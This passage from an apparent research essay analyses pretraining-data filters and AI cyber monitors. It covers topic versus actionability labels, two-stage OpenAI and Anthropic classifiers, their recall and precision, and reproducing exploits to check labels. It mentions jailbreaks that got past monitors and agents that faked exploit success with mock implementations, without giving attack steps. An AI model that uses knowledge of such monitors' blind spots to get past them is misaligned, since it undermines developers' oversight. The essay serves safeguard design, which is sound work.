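Intrusion reports similarly include the attackers' methods, and sometimes their ransom notes, in an account by somebody trying to stop them. An intent filter would therefore probably remove some reports that it should keep by its own definition. The paper doesn't test this directly, and the prompt's precision was slightly higher on illegal activities (0.77) than on hate and violence (0.73). But the hospital incident account from earlier describes a crime from beginning to end, and such a classifier mistakes pages like that for harmful ones.

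A command quoted in an intrusion report works exactly as it did for the attacker, whereas a newspaper can print a slogan without spreading the attacker's message. An intent filter that removed the Medusa advisory would be wrong by its own standard, because the advisory's purpose is defensive. An actionability standard would justify removing the advisory's appendix of commands, but not most of the rest. Training the classifier to recognise intent better would keep the hospital account in the pretraining data, but it would also keep the commands.

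### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Mendu and colleagues left it to future work to train a model on their filtered text. Chen and colleagues did run that experiment, for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They labeled documents as either harmful or harmless and compared six ways of assigning the label, which fall into five types:

- **Fine-tuned classifier:** a small language model that they trained on examples of harmful and harmless text.
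- **Prompted classifier:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instructions to flag anything that violated a "constitution," a written set of rules about CBRN content. They also tried a second constitution that focused on a different aspect of the subject.
- **Holdout loss:** a comparison between an ordinary model and a "canary" model specialised in harmful CBRN text. If the canary predicts a document's words much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful text. The researchers made one canary by further training and another by putting harmful documents in a model's prompt.
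- **FastText:** a very cheap classifier that scores words and pairs of neighbouring words.
- **Name matching:** a measure of how densely a document mentions names from a list of hazardous ones.

Name matching can only track topic, and FastText probably won't do much better, although word pairs might pick up some of the phrasing of instructions. Holdout loss has a similar but less obvious weakness, because a history of a weapon and a manual for building it share a lot of vocabulary, and the canary might predict both well. The fine-tuned and prompted classifiers could judge how much a text helps its reader, but whether they do depends on the constitution and the training examples.

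Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents to test the classifiers on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. For the harmless documents, the model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models. For the harmful ones, a version of the model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. They built their filter on the fine-tuned classifier because it took much less compute to run.

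They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. At the threshold they highlight, filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing on these multiple-choice questions would give 25%, so the advantage over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on ordinary science, general knowledge, prose and code didn't fall significantly. This is better evidence than a classifier score because it shows an effect on a trained model. But even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, and it's unclear how large the effect would be for a model that would score much higher without filtering.

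The researchers also tried a two-step filter that combined the fine-tuned classifier with the prompted one, which had scored highest in the test on synthetic documents. Models trained on the combined filter's output did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text, so the classifiers' ranking on synthetic documents was a poor guide to how well they would work as filters. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that the definition of harm may be too nuanced to put in a prompt, while a classifier can learn it from labeled examples. They didn't test these explanations separately.

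### When a test rewards detecting the topic

All the harmful synthetic documents answer questions about hazardous topics, while all the harmless ones answer questions about ordinary science. A classifier could therefore do very well by learning which subjects appear in WMDP, without learning to tell a usable procedure from a historical account of the same weapon.

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 100 working ransomware programs, each with notes that mention ransomware, and 100 pages of ordinary programming advice. A rule that flags any document containing the word "ransomware" would get an F1 of 1. If the developer replaces the programming advice with 100 accounts of ransomware incidents, the same rule flags all 200 documents. Recall is still 100%, but precision drops to 50% and F1 to 0.67. A developer can tell whether a classifier judges actionability only if the test set holds the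 topic constant.

Some other evidence also fits topic detection. Adding the list of hazardous names to the fine-tuned classifier didn't consistently improve the filter, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier was already catching much of the text containing those names. They also reviewed samples of flagged text by hand and found that these matched the information they wanted to remove, but they published no error rate and didn't report whether any of the flagged text was narrative.

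The WMDP questions have a similar limitation as a measure of filtering. They are multiple-choice questions that test whether a model knows a fact, which it could have learned as easily from a history book as from a manual. A filter that removed both would lower the model's score at least as much as one that removed only the manual.

Chen and colleagues' label may still have suited their purpose. Their filter left performance on ordinary chemistry and biology largely intact, so it was not removing science in general. If few people need a model that knows much about nuclear weapons, a narrow topic label does little damage. The same reasoning may apply to O'Brien and colleagues' filter, which removes text on dual-use biology topics. Cybersecurity is different because many of the people who need text on the hazardous topic are defenders.

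Other work on pretraining data uses different designs but doesn't directly address this problem. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scores web text for harmfulness, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters individual tokens (words or fragments of words) rather than whole documents.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about cyber text

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their training data in system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models), launch posts and summaries for the European Union. In the 2025 and 2026 descriptions covered here, neither company says it filters cybersecurity text out of pretraining, so there is no label to examine. Phrases such as "filtered for safety" could include a cyber filter, and Google, Meta and other developers may have different practices.

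OpenAI gives the most detail about its biology filtering. In the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, OpenAI says it reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o and removed harmful content "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge." *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same models, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. For GPT-5, OpenAI used safety classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive material, and it gives sexual content involving minors as an example.

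GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a more telling case because it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help. A filter for attack text would have been an obvious thing for OpenAI to mention. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes general filtering for quality and safety, and lists keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files as possible ways to remove illegal content. The data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names only personal information as something the company filters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the composition of the pretraining data as a way to make the model behave better,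 but doesn't suggest that it limits cyber knowledge. The cyber safeguards OpenAI listed before the release were training the model to refuse harmful requests, protections against misuse, and monitoring.

Anthropic's descriptions are similarly general. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as ways to remove illegal content. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification without naming a hazard.

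Anthropic has, however, tried to limit some models' cyber skills during training. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" in Claude Opus 4.7, but the quotation doesn't explain how. Anthropic was a little more specific in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), writing that it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks." These tasks are presumably exercises in which a model practises skills such as finding or exploiting a flaw. A developer can leave them out and still pretrain the model on hacking tutorials from the web.

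Opus 5 still became much better at cyber tasks, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general ability, and Anthropic gives a similar explanation for any cyber skill Claude Sonnet 5 has. Quartz (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, almost level with Mythos 5 at 80%, but produced working exploits for only 4 challenges, compared with Mythos 5's 13. Leaving out practice on cyber tasks may have held back exploitation more than discovery. But Mythos 5 is a generally stronger model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the missing tasks from the models' other differences. It is even weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer removed the instructional text.

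Outside the companies' documents, people have at least discussed a cyber filter. A comment in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a discussion thread by the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, raises the question of how well a developer could remove offensive cyber knowledge without damaging ordinary software engineering skills. The writer of a forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, is more optimistic and thinks it would be easy to train a classifier to detect offensive security information. The post suggests excluding specific vulnerabilities and exploits, including all CVEs, the numbered public records of known software flaws. This topic label would catch many exploits, but also the security bulletins that tell administrators what to patch and any intrusion report that names the flaw the attackers used.

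## Making and checking actionability labels

A developer building an actionability filter would need far more labeled examples than security experts could read. Usually, experts write rules and label a few hundred texts, a large language model applies the rules to many more, and the developer trains a small classifier to reproduce the large model's labels. Maini and colleagues built their harmfulness scores roughly this way, with GPT-4 and a smaller Llama model rating web pages on five levels of risk. Mistakes at any step carry over to the next, so each step needs its own check.

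### Written rules and expert labels

*CyberDualEval* (2026) has a rubric close to what an actionability label needs. Annotators score proofs of concept by how much effort it would take to turn them into misuse, such as unauthorized access or a real disruption of service. Low scores mean that misuse would require major new exploit research. Higher scores go to an "exploit-relevant foothold" and then to a "dangerous exploit primitive," a capability that an attacker can build on directly. If the effort is hard to judge, annotators consider what kind of practitioner could do the remaining work. They must also give the written description of each case priority over rules of thumb about that type of vulnerability. This helps keep them from labeling by topic, for example by giving every memory bug a high score.

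Experts with good rules still disagree. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts independently reviewed 300 requests, discussed the borderline ones, and kept a request only if all three agreed that it suited its category. The study used 150 requests. Requiring unanimity produces clean labels, but the discarded requests probably include many that a classifier would also find hard, so a test on the rest will overstate the classifier's accuracy. A developer could keep the disputed requests as a second test set, with each expert's vote recorded.

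*Paved with True Intents* (2026) does nearly the reverse. Three small classifiers score a pool of prompts, and people label only those with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. This focuses the annotators on the prompts whose classification is least certain. But no person reviews a prompt that the classifiers get wrong with high confidence, such as a harmless encryption script scored as almost certainly harmful. Labeling a random sample of the remaining prompts would catch some of these mistakes.

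### When the majority of the text decides the label

Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, labeled text by actionability for a very different purpose. They wanted to know whether victims of technology-facilitated abuse, such as stalking through phones and online accounts, can find advice they can use. They took 2,797 questions from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking and collected web pages, Reddit threads and chatbot answers that might help. Each text got one of three labels:

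- Actionable: it gives concrete instructions that the person could follow.
- Informative: it recommends something useful but doesn't explain how to do it.
- Not Actionable: it gives only vague advice or no concrete technical guidance.

The choice between the first two labels depends on whether most of the relevant technical guidance includes steps that the reader can carry out. If it does, the text is Actionable. A single good instruction among many general suggestions isn't enough.

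Three language models (Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 12B) each chose a label, and the majority label was used. To check the majority vote, two people labeled 50 chatbot answers and three people labeled 100 web pages, then settled their differences. Compared with the settled labels, the majority vote had an F1 score of 0.81 on both sets, averaged over the three possible labels. For the Actionable label on web pages, which is the closest to what a hazard filter would look for, it found 24 of 31 pages and wrongly labeled 5 others Actionable. With so few pages, its true recall could be from about 60% to 90%.

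The people agreed with each other less than that F1 score might suggest. Their Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was only 0.40 on the chatbot answers, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 on the web pages. *BioDisclose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.932 for a four-level rubric on how much restricted biomedical detail a model's answer discloses, so people can apply this kind of label consistently. Agreement may have been lower on web pages and chat advice because they are messier than answers to a fixed set of test requests. Security reports are messy too, so a developer shouldn't count on agreement as high as 0.932.

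A majority rule suits advice, because a frightened person who has to find one usable step in forty paragraphs of anecdotes hasn't received much help. But if 29 pages of an intrusion report describe what a gang did and one page lists working commands, the report wouldn't be Actionable under this rule, even though an attacker could copy the commands and ignore the rest. Tabassum and colleagues also label texts dominated by unsafe content Not Actionable, which makes sense for victims but would be the wrong label in a hazard classifier.

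The same study used a better rule for hazards when it checked accuracy. The researchers labeled a text Damaging Guidance if even one recommendation could put a victim in more danger or destroy evidence, such as resetting a phone without first saving what is on it, however good the rest of the text was. They gave this label to 17.3% of the relevant web pages they audited. An actionability label for attack text should likewise take the highest level that any self-contained part of the text reaches. Long documents will then score high more often because they have more parts, which is a reason to record which part earned the score.

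### How the cut-off changes a comparison

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) studied why models lose their safety training when developers train them further. They trained three versions of a Llama model to handle harmful requests, one with fixed refusal sentences, one with an existing chat model's ordinary answers, and one with their own method, NEST, which teaches the model to explain what is wrong with each request. They gave each version 520 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate how specific and actionable any harmful content in the answers was, from 1 (none or negligible) to 5 (step-by-step detail that a bad actor could use directly). An answer counted as actionable if it wasn't a refusal and its rating reached a cut-off.

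| Safety training | Actionable answers, cut-off 3 | Actionable answers, cut-off 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| Fixed refusals | 23.5% | 4.0% |
| Chat model's answers | 21.9% | 3.3% |
| NEST | 20.8% | 5.2% |

NEST does best at a cut-off of 3, which Zhang and colleagues use in their main results. They point out that it does worse than both other methods at the stricter cut-off of 4. There, NEST gave about 27 actionable answers, compared with 21 and 17 for the others, but differences of that size could easily be chance, so they don't show that NEST makes a model leak more of the worst detail. The main result is nearly as fragile, since NEST's lead over the chat model's answers at a cut-off of 3 is about six responses.

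The rubric describes only the two ends of the scale, so GPT-4o had no definition of what separates a 3 from a 4. A developer labeling attack text can avoid some of this trouble by describing every level in words, publishing the count at each level, and choosing the cut-off before seeing the results.

The judge's accuracy also needs checking at the cut-off the filter will use. On the 0 to 4 actionability scale, a filter that removes instructional text cuts between 2 and 3. Confusing 3 with 4 doesn't change what the filter removes, but confusing 2 with 3 either removes intrusion reports or keeps partial tutorials. In *BioDisclose*, the automated judge's F1 was 0.817 averaged across the four levels but 0.882 at the boundary that mattered most, with precision of 0.854 and recall of 0.911. Some errors came from mistaking generic scientific quantities for operational details. A cybersecurity judge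 might make the same mistake with version numbers and network ports, which appear in security bulletins as often as in attack instructions.

### A test that a topic detector can pass

As in Chen and colleagues' synthetic test, a classifier can do well by detecting the topic if all the harmless texts are about something else. On 100 instructional texts about attacks and 100 texts about gardening and tax law, a pure topic detector gets every one right. If the developer adds 400 narrative texts about attacks, such as news stories and intrusion reports, the detector flags those too. Recall stays at 100%, but precision drops to 20% because only 100 of the 500 flagged texts are instructional.

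For any topic detector, with I instructional texts and N narrative texts in the test,

precision = I / (I + N)

The formula doesn't include off-topic texts, so adding pages about gardening to the test wouldn't change the detector's precision, but adding narrative texts could. A mix of four narrative texts to each instructional one isn't extreme, since discussion of illegal activities also far outnumbered promotion of them in the FineWeb pages that Mendu and colleagues labeled.

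Adding narrative texts exposes a classifier that only detects topic, but a better score doesn't prove that a classifier has learned actionability. If the narrative texts all came from security companies and the instructional ones from hacking forums, a classifier could tell them apart by recognising the style of a corporate blog. It could also use differences in length, date or choice of techniques. The remedy is to remove differences other than actionability by using matched pairs. Both texts in a pair cover the same technique, such as stealing the passwords stored on a Windows machine, with the same tool and about the same length and vocabulary. One text reports that a gang used the technique and what happened next, while the other explains how to carry it out.

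The developer counts a pair as correct only if the classifier flags the instructional text and doesn't flag the narrative one. A topic detector treats both alike, so it gets no pairs right, while flipping a coin for each text would get about a quarter of them right. The pair score is harder to inflate than precision. On 100 such pairs, the topic detector would still have a precision of 50%, which sounds much better than 20% even though the detector hasn't changed.

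*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a classifier for users' requests, shows that developers can make pairs in bulk. The classifier's developers had a language model write harmful requests, each with a harmless twin that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary. For instance, a request about committing arson could be paired with one about how investigators trace an accelerant. The source data contains 155,769 harmless twins.

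However, these pairs differ in intent, and the builders also kept operational detail out of the harmless side. Intent and actionability therefore change together, so a classifier could learn either one. Testing actionability alone requires pairs with the same purpose on both sides, such as a well-meant hacking tutorial and a well-meant summary of the same technique.

Half of such a test set is usable attack instructions. The developer can avoid giving attackers anything new by cutting public tutorials down to narratives rather than expanding intrusion reports into tutorials. But if a language model wrote all the narratives and people wrote all the tutorials, the classifier could learn to recognise the model's prose. To prevent this, the developer would need to have the same model reword the tutorials too, without adding anything to them.

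Pairs also have to stay together when the developer divides the data into training and test sets. HaloGuard's builders put each request, its twin and all their variations and translations into the same set, because a classifier trained on one twin might recognise the other by its subject. *Bridging MITRE ATT&CK and OSC&R* (2026) deals with a similar problem in threat reports, where sentences from the same report share details and writing style. Splitting these sentences at random puts near-duplicates in both sets and inflates the scores, so the study set aside four whole reports for testing, with 451 of its 2,254 text segments. This prevents the overlap, but four reports are a small sample of how people write about attacks.

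### Code blocks, commands and other surface cues

Instructional text tends to have code blocks, numbered steps and imperative verbs. A classifier can label much of this text correctly by counting these features, but it would then miss instructions in plain prose and flag harmless code.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found classifiers doing something like this. They trained small classifiers on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to recognise malicious requests, and accuracy was above 98% on requests similar to the training data. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers got only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests right and flagged the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the same requests to remove the instructional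 phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% in the cases tested. A much simpler method that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original test, so the classifiers probably didn't need to learn much more than word and phrase patterns to score well on it.

A classifier is probably more likely to rely on formatting for actionability than for other labels, because instructional form and instructional content usually occur together. Evidence from other labels suggests that classifiers learn formatting cues easily. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding such shortcuts in text classifiers. In one set of preferred and rejected answers, those with more than three bullet points had about six times the odds of being rejected. In the safety portion, answers with eight or more line breaks had about twice the odds of rejection.

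*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 web documents that a small safety classifier had put in its most severe category. The audit confirmed only 2.7% of them as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical false positives included source code and lookups of who owns a web domain, both everyday material for a network defender. The classifier scored harm in general, so a filter specific to cybersecurity might do better, but a developer would have to audit the documents it flagged to find out.

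Style can also cause errors in the training labels that the large model supplies. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in different styles while keeping their meaning. When the answers were told as stories, the share of unsafe answers missed rose by 24 percentage points for one safety judge, and by 20 and 12 points for two others. Bullet points made all the judges slightly more accurate. The story result is worrying for attack text because intrusion reports are stories, so a judge with this weakness could miss a complete attack procedure told in the past tense.

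Some newer evidence is more reassuring. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed text before or after 600 model replies and found that most of the eight judges they tested barely changed their verdicts. Changes of tone alone flipped at most 2.1% of verdicts, and only on the weaker judges. But they left the replies unchanged, so the result doesn't cover instructions rewritten entirely as a story. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that panels of models agreed better with people than single models did, but wording swayed even the best panels.

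A developer can test for these shortcuts with texts whose form suggests the wrong label. One group would be complete attack procedures written in ordinary paragraphs, with no code blocks and no commands addressed to the reader. Another would be harmless code with step-by-step notes, such as a script that encrypts a company's own backups. A third would be intrusion reports full of file fingerprints and log entries, which look technical but contain no usable instructions. A classifier that relies on form will miss the first group and flag the other two. HaloGuard's training pairs had the same code blocks, tables and other wrappers on both sides, so the classifier could not infer the label from the wrapper.

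### Reproducing the attack as a check

Raters can only estimate how much work a text leaves its reader. A tester can check more directly by following the text on isolated, disposable machines and seeing whether the attack works. AI agents have made such tests fairly cheap for software vulnerabilities. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system of cooperating agents that reproduced 428 of 841 recent vulnerabilities. Successful attempts averaged about $2 and 18 minutes, and failed ones averaged up to $4 and 35 minutes. Another system, described in *NICE* (2026), succeeded in 60 of 110 cases, with attempts averaging 73 cents and about an hour.

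At those prices, a developer could check 300 labeled texts for $200 to $1,200, plus the cost of human review. Checking every document in a corpus is impractical, so reproduction is mainly useful for testing whether the raters' labels are accurate. It only helps with texts at the top of the scale, since a news story has no instructions for the tester to follow. Staging an attack that needs a whole company network also costs much more than reproducing a flaw in one program.

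A reported success may be false. The system in *CVE-Factory* (2026) reported 499 successes in 554 attempts, but 187 of those successes failed when people checked them. In 94 cases, the agents had built a mock implementation, or stand-in, instead of using the real vulnerable software.

Failures are just as hard to interpret, because many have nothing to do with the attack instructions. Of the 88 failures in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026), 52 happened while the system was setting up the vulnerable software, and only 16 happened at the exploitation stage. *AutoSUT* (2026) similarly notes that when imitating attackers from ATT&CK data, even a correct procedure fails in the wrong environment. The developer should therefore get the target software running first and use the same setup for both texts in a matched pair. If the instructional text then works and the narrative one doesn't, the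 difference probably comes from the texts.

The larger difficulty is that a capable tester can supply what the text leaves out. CVE-GENIE was tested on 15 vulnerabilities that it could reproduce reliably with full information. Given only the short public description of each, it still reproduced 9. If a working attack were enough for level 4, those 9 descriptions would be level 4, though most people would put them at 1 or 2. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that goes further, using a language model to turn threat reports and a description of the target environment into executable commands. Both systems do work that, for labeling purposes, is supposed to be left to the reader.

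The person testing a label has to be about as skilled as the scale's assumed reader, who has roughly a year of security experience. Mu and colleagues' list of default settings is a good model for this because it specified in advance what the analysts could fill in for themselves. Holding an AI agent to such a list would be difficult, but a reviewer could count the steps in the agent's log that didn't come from the text, as a rough measure of what the text left out.

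The check also produces dangerous material. For each success, CVE-GENIE stores a working exploit and a copy of the vulnerable machine. Of the 428 vulnerabilities it reproduced, 231 had no proof of concept available beforehand. A developer who tests incomplete texts this way could end up with better attack instructions than anything in the corpus being filtered. Deleting each exploit and recording only whether it worked would avoid that, but then nobody else could verify the label without repeating the attack.

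## Detecting the subject first and judging actionability second

Judging how much a passage would help a reader carry out an attack requires a fairly capable model, and running one over hundreds of millions of web pages would take a great deal of compute. Most of those pages have nothing to do with cybersecurity, so a developer can first run a fast topic classifier on every page to find the cyber text, then use a slower model to judge what that text would let somebody do. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter has a similar structure, with a keyword list in front of a more compute-intensive classifier.

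If the first stage wrongly flags a page about gardening, the second stage can clear it and the developer loses only a little computing time, but the second stage can't catch a ransomware tutorial that the first stage misses. The developer therefore sets the first threshold low, accepting poor precision to get high recall. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this arrangement for biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers find the relevant content and a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) reviews it. This kind of safety reasoning can still take a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches.

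### How OpenAI's cyber monitor works

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for users' prompts, the model's answers and its use of outside tools. The first stage determines only whether the content is about cybersecurity. The second stage is a reasoning model that compares the content with a written policy and places it in one of three categories, or in none:

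- Low-risk dual use: instructions, code or actions that have a legitimate or educational purpose but could support an attack.
- High-risk dual use: complex exploitation, searches for vulnerabilities by AI agents, scanning on a large scale, or the use of offensive tools against well-defended systems, as long as nothing destructive happens.
- Harmful actions: help with unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems, such as working malware or the theft of passwords and data.

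OpenAI forbids the harmful actions and restricts high-risk dual use. Logged-in users could get high-risk help by default, but frequent users of that help had to verify their identity. The monitor's output also let OpenAI send some risky traffic to a less capable model and record each account's behaviour.

The second stage uses a reasoning model that receives its policy as text each time it runs, so OpenAI can change the rules by editing that text. An ordinary classifier learns its rules from labeled examples, so changing them requires new labels and retraining. A developer could also judge actionability from a written policy, by giving the definitions of the 0 to 4 scale to one of the two open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released for this kind of work.

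It's unclear how well such a model would apply the scale. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it applied all of them correctly. The larger model got 46.3% of the cases right, the smaller one 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal version 52.2%. This scoring is strict, and a model could do much better on a single rule. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat a model that reasons directly from the policy, so for a large corpus it may make more sense to have the reasoning model label a sample and train a smaller second-stage classifier on those labels.

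OpenAI later expanded the first stage, starting with two of the GPT-5.6 models, the generation before GPT-6 Astra. It combined an updated version of the older topic classifiers with classifiers that read the model's activations, as Alfano and colleagues' monitor does. OpenAI kept this design for Astra in September 2026. Content goes to the second stage if any classifier flags it, so recall should rise, but the second stage has more false alarms to clear. In higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers can also pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

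A pretraining filter could also use activation classifiers, but the developer would have to run an existing model over every page to get the activations. That might take too much compute for a first stage whose main advantage is needing little of it.

### Results on deliberately hard cases

OpenAI tested the two stages of the Codex monitor on different material. For the topic classifier, it used prompts and answers that resembled ordinary traffic, synthetically labeled as cyber or not, and set the threshold for at least 90% recall. It published no precision figure. For the second stage, cybersecurity experts labeled a set of difficult cases, and the monitor had to separate harmful actions and high-risk dual use from everything else.

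| Second stage, hard cases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Most real conversations are easier to classify than these test cases, so recall on ordinary traffic is probably higher than these figures. Some of the cases were successful jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so that version would have scored zero on them. Others were on the border between low-risk and high-risk dual use, where OpenAI says even experts may disagree.

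Precision in ordinary use could be higher or lower than on a test set. A monitor should make fewer mistakes on easy harmless conversations, but harmful conversations are much rarer in real traffic than in a test set, which lowers precision. OpenAI lists limited precision among the system's remaining risks, because false alarms give human reviewers more to read and can delay finding a real attacker.

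A developer planning a pretraining filter would rather know the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. It can be worked out from precision and recall, but only with the share of hazardous items in the test set:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × h / (1 − h)

Here h is the hazardous share, which OpenAI doesn't give. For the model's answers, the part of the formula before h is 2.8, so the monitor raised 2.8 false alarms for every hazardous answer in the set. If 10% of the answers were hazardous, it flagged about 31% of the harmless ones, and if 20% were hazardous, it flagged about 70%. For prompts, the corresponding rates are 15% and 33%. So on borderline cases, the monitor may well have flagged a large share of the harmless prompts and answers.

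OpenAI later reported recall for both stages together on GPT-5.6. The system caught 80.6% of the hazardous cyber cases overall, 74.9% judging by prompts and 79.8% judging by answers. The overall figure is presumably higher because catching either the prompt or the answer counts. In biology, overall recall was 94.8%. The gap could mean that cyber text is harder to judge, or just that the biology test was easier. The GPT-5.6 test set also included synthetic cases and cases that OpenAI's investigators had found, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for Codex. Without precision, they also don't show how many harmless conversations the system flagged.

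OpenAI says the second stage performs about as well for GPT-5.6 and Astra as it did for GPT-5.5, which suggests that it hasn't improved much. Experts hired to test the Codex monitor had found 132 cases that it should have blocked but didn't. False alarms also remain a problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards, which also look for unauthorised actions by the model itself, might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

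### Actionability, severity and authorization

Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 sort cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing malware, evading security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, guessing or stealing passwords | Block until it can limit access to people it trusts |
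| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, incident response, news, education | Allow |

Neither company categorizes text by how much of an attack it supplies. OpenAI's low-risk category explicitly includes instructions and code, so a complete tutorial on breaking into a practice machine could count as low-risk and still score 4 for actionability. OpenAI's reference to executable malware under harmful actions comes closest to an actionability test, since a program that runs leaves its user less to do than a description of one.

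Anthropic's lists mostly name activities. Level of detail matters in the benign category, which includes "high-level descriptions of cyber activity" even if the activity itself is prohibited. A news story about ransomware is therefore acceptable, even though a request to write ransomware is not. An intrusion report that names each tool the attackers used, in order, is harder to classify. It is more than a high-level description and covers several prohibited activities, but incident response is benign. The purpose of the request would probably determine the label.

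Severity explains more of the categories. OpenAI separates low-risk from high-risk dual use by how complex the techniques are, how large the activity is and how well defended the target is. Anthropic prohibits activities that are overtly criminal, could do very great harm, or help attackers far more than defenders. It prohibits some activities that it concedes defenders regularly carry out, such as evading security software in tests, because of the potential damage. A rater could apply much of this to a web page, since the page usually shows what kind of attack it concerns, but the score would measure severity rather than actionability.

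Anthropic also uses uplift, at least for finding vulnerabilities. Fable 5 should not find flaws that other widely available models would miss, while flaws that existing tools can find are low-risk. Anthropic's scheme for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month would have given an attacker something new. The same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, but its actionability label would be the same as in 2021.

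Authorization is the greatest difficulty in moving these categories to web text. Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with whose permission. OpenAI's tests of Astra illustrate how much can depend on authorization. The model completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary access, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives selected organisations fuller access for defensive work. For attack exercises by red teams, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

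A web page explaining how to write an exploit has no equivalent of Daybreak Blue. Its author may have had permission to test a system, but that permission doesn't extend to readers or to a model trained on the page. The source website provides a little context, but even a respected security company's blog can contain a working exploit. OpenAI can also apply a stricter refusal policy to an account that has behaved suspiciously, which a pretraining filter can't do.

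Without authorization as a criterion, "high-risk dual use" becomes a list of subjects such as exploit development and penetration testing. A pretraining filter that copied this category would have to keep or remove all text on each subject, so it would have the same problem as topic labels, only with narrower topics. A pretraining filter can still use the two-stage structure, but the second stage needs a different policy.

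Anthropic's experience with biology shows how much a developer can gain by replacing a broad topic classifier. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests and sent users to a less capable model. Anthropic announced a narrower classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026). It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

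A drop that large suggests that most of what a topic classifier blocks in ordinary use is easy to tell apart from dangerous material. Most of the improvement could come from a more precise list of subjects, since the new classifier mainly let through questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and it still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. Telling an intrusion report from a tutorial on the same technique is harder because the subject is identical. Anthropic says that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content but gives no recall figure, so some of the 85% drop may also come from missing more of that content.

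Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction on cyber requests a few weeks earlier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier the company trained after researchers at Amazon found a way past the original safeguards. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The same design on a million documents

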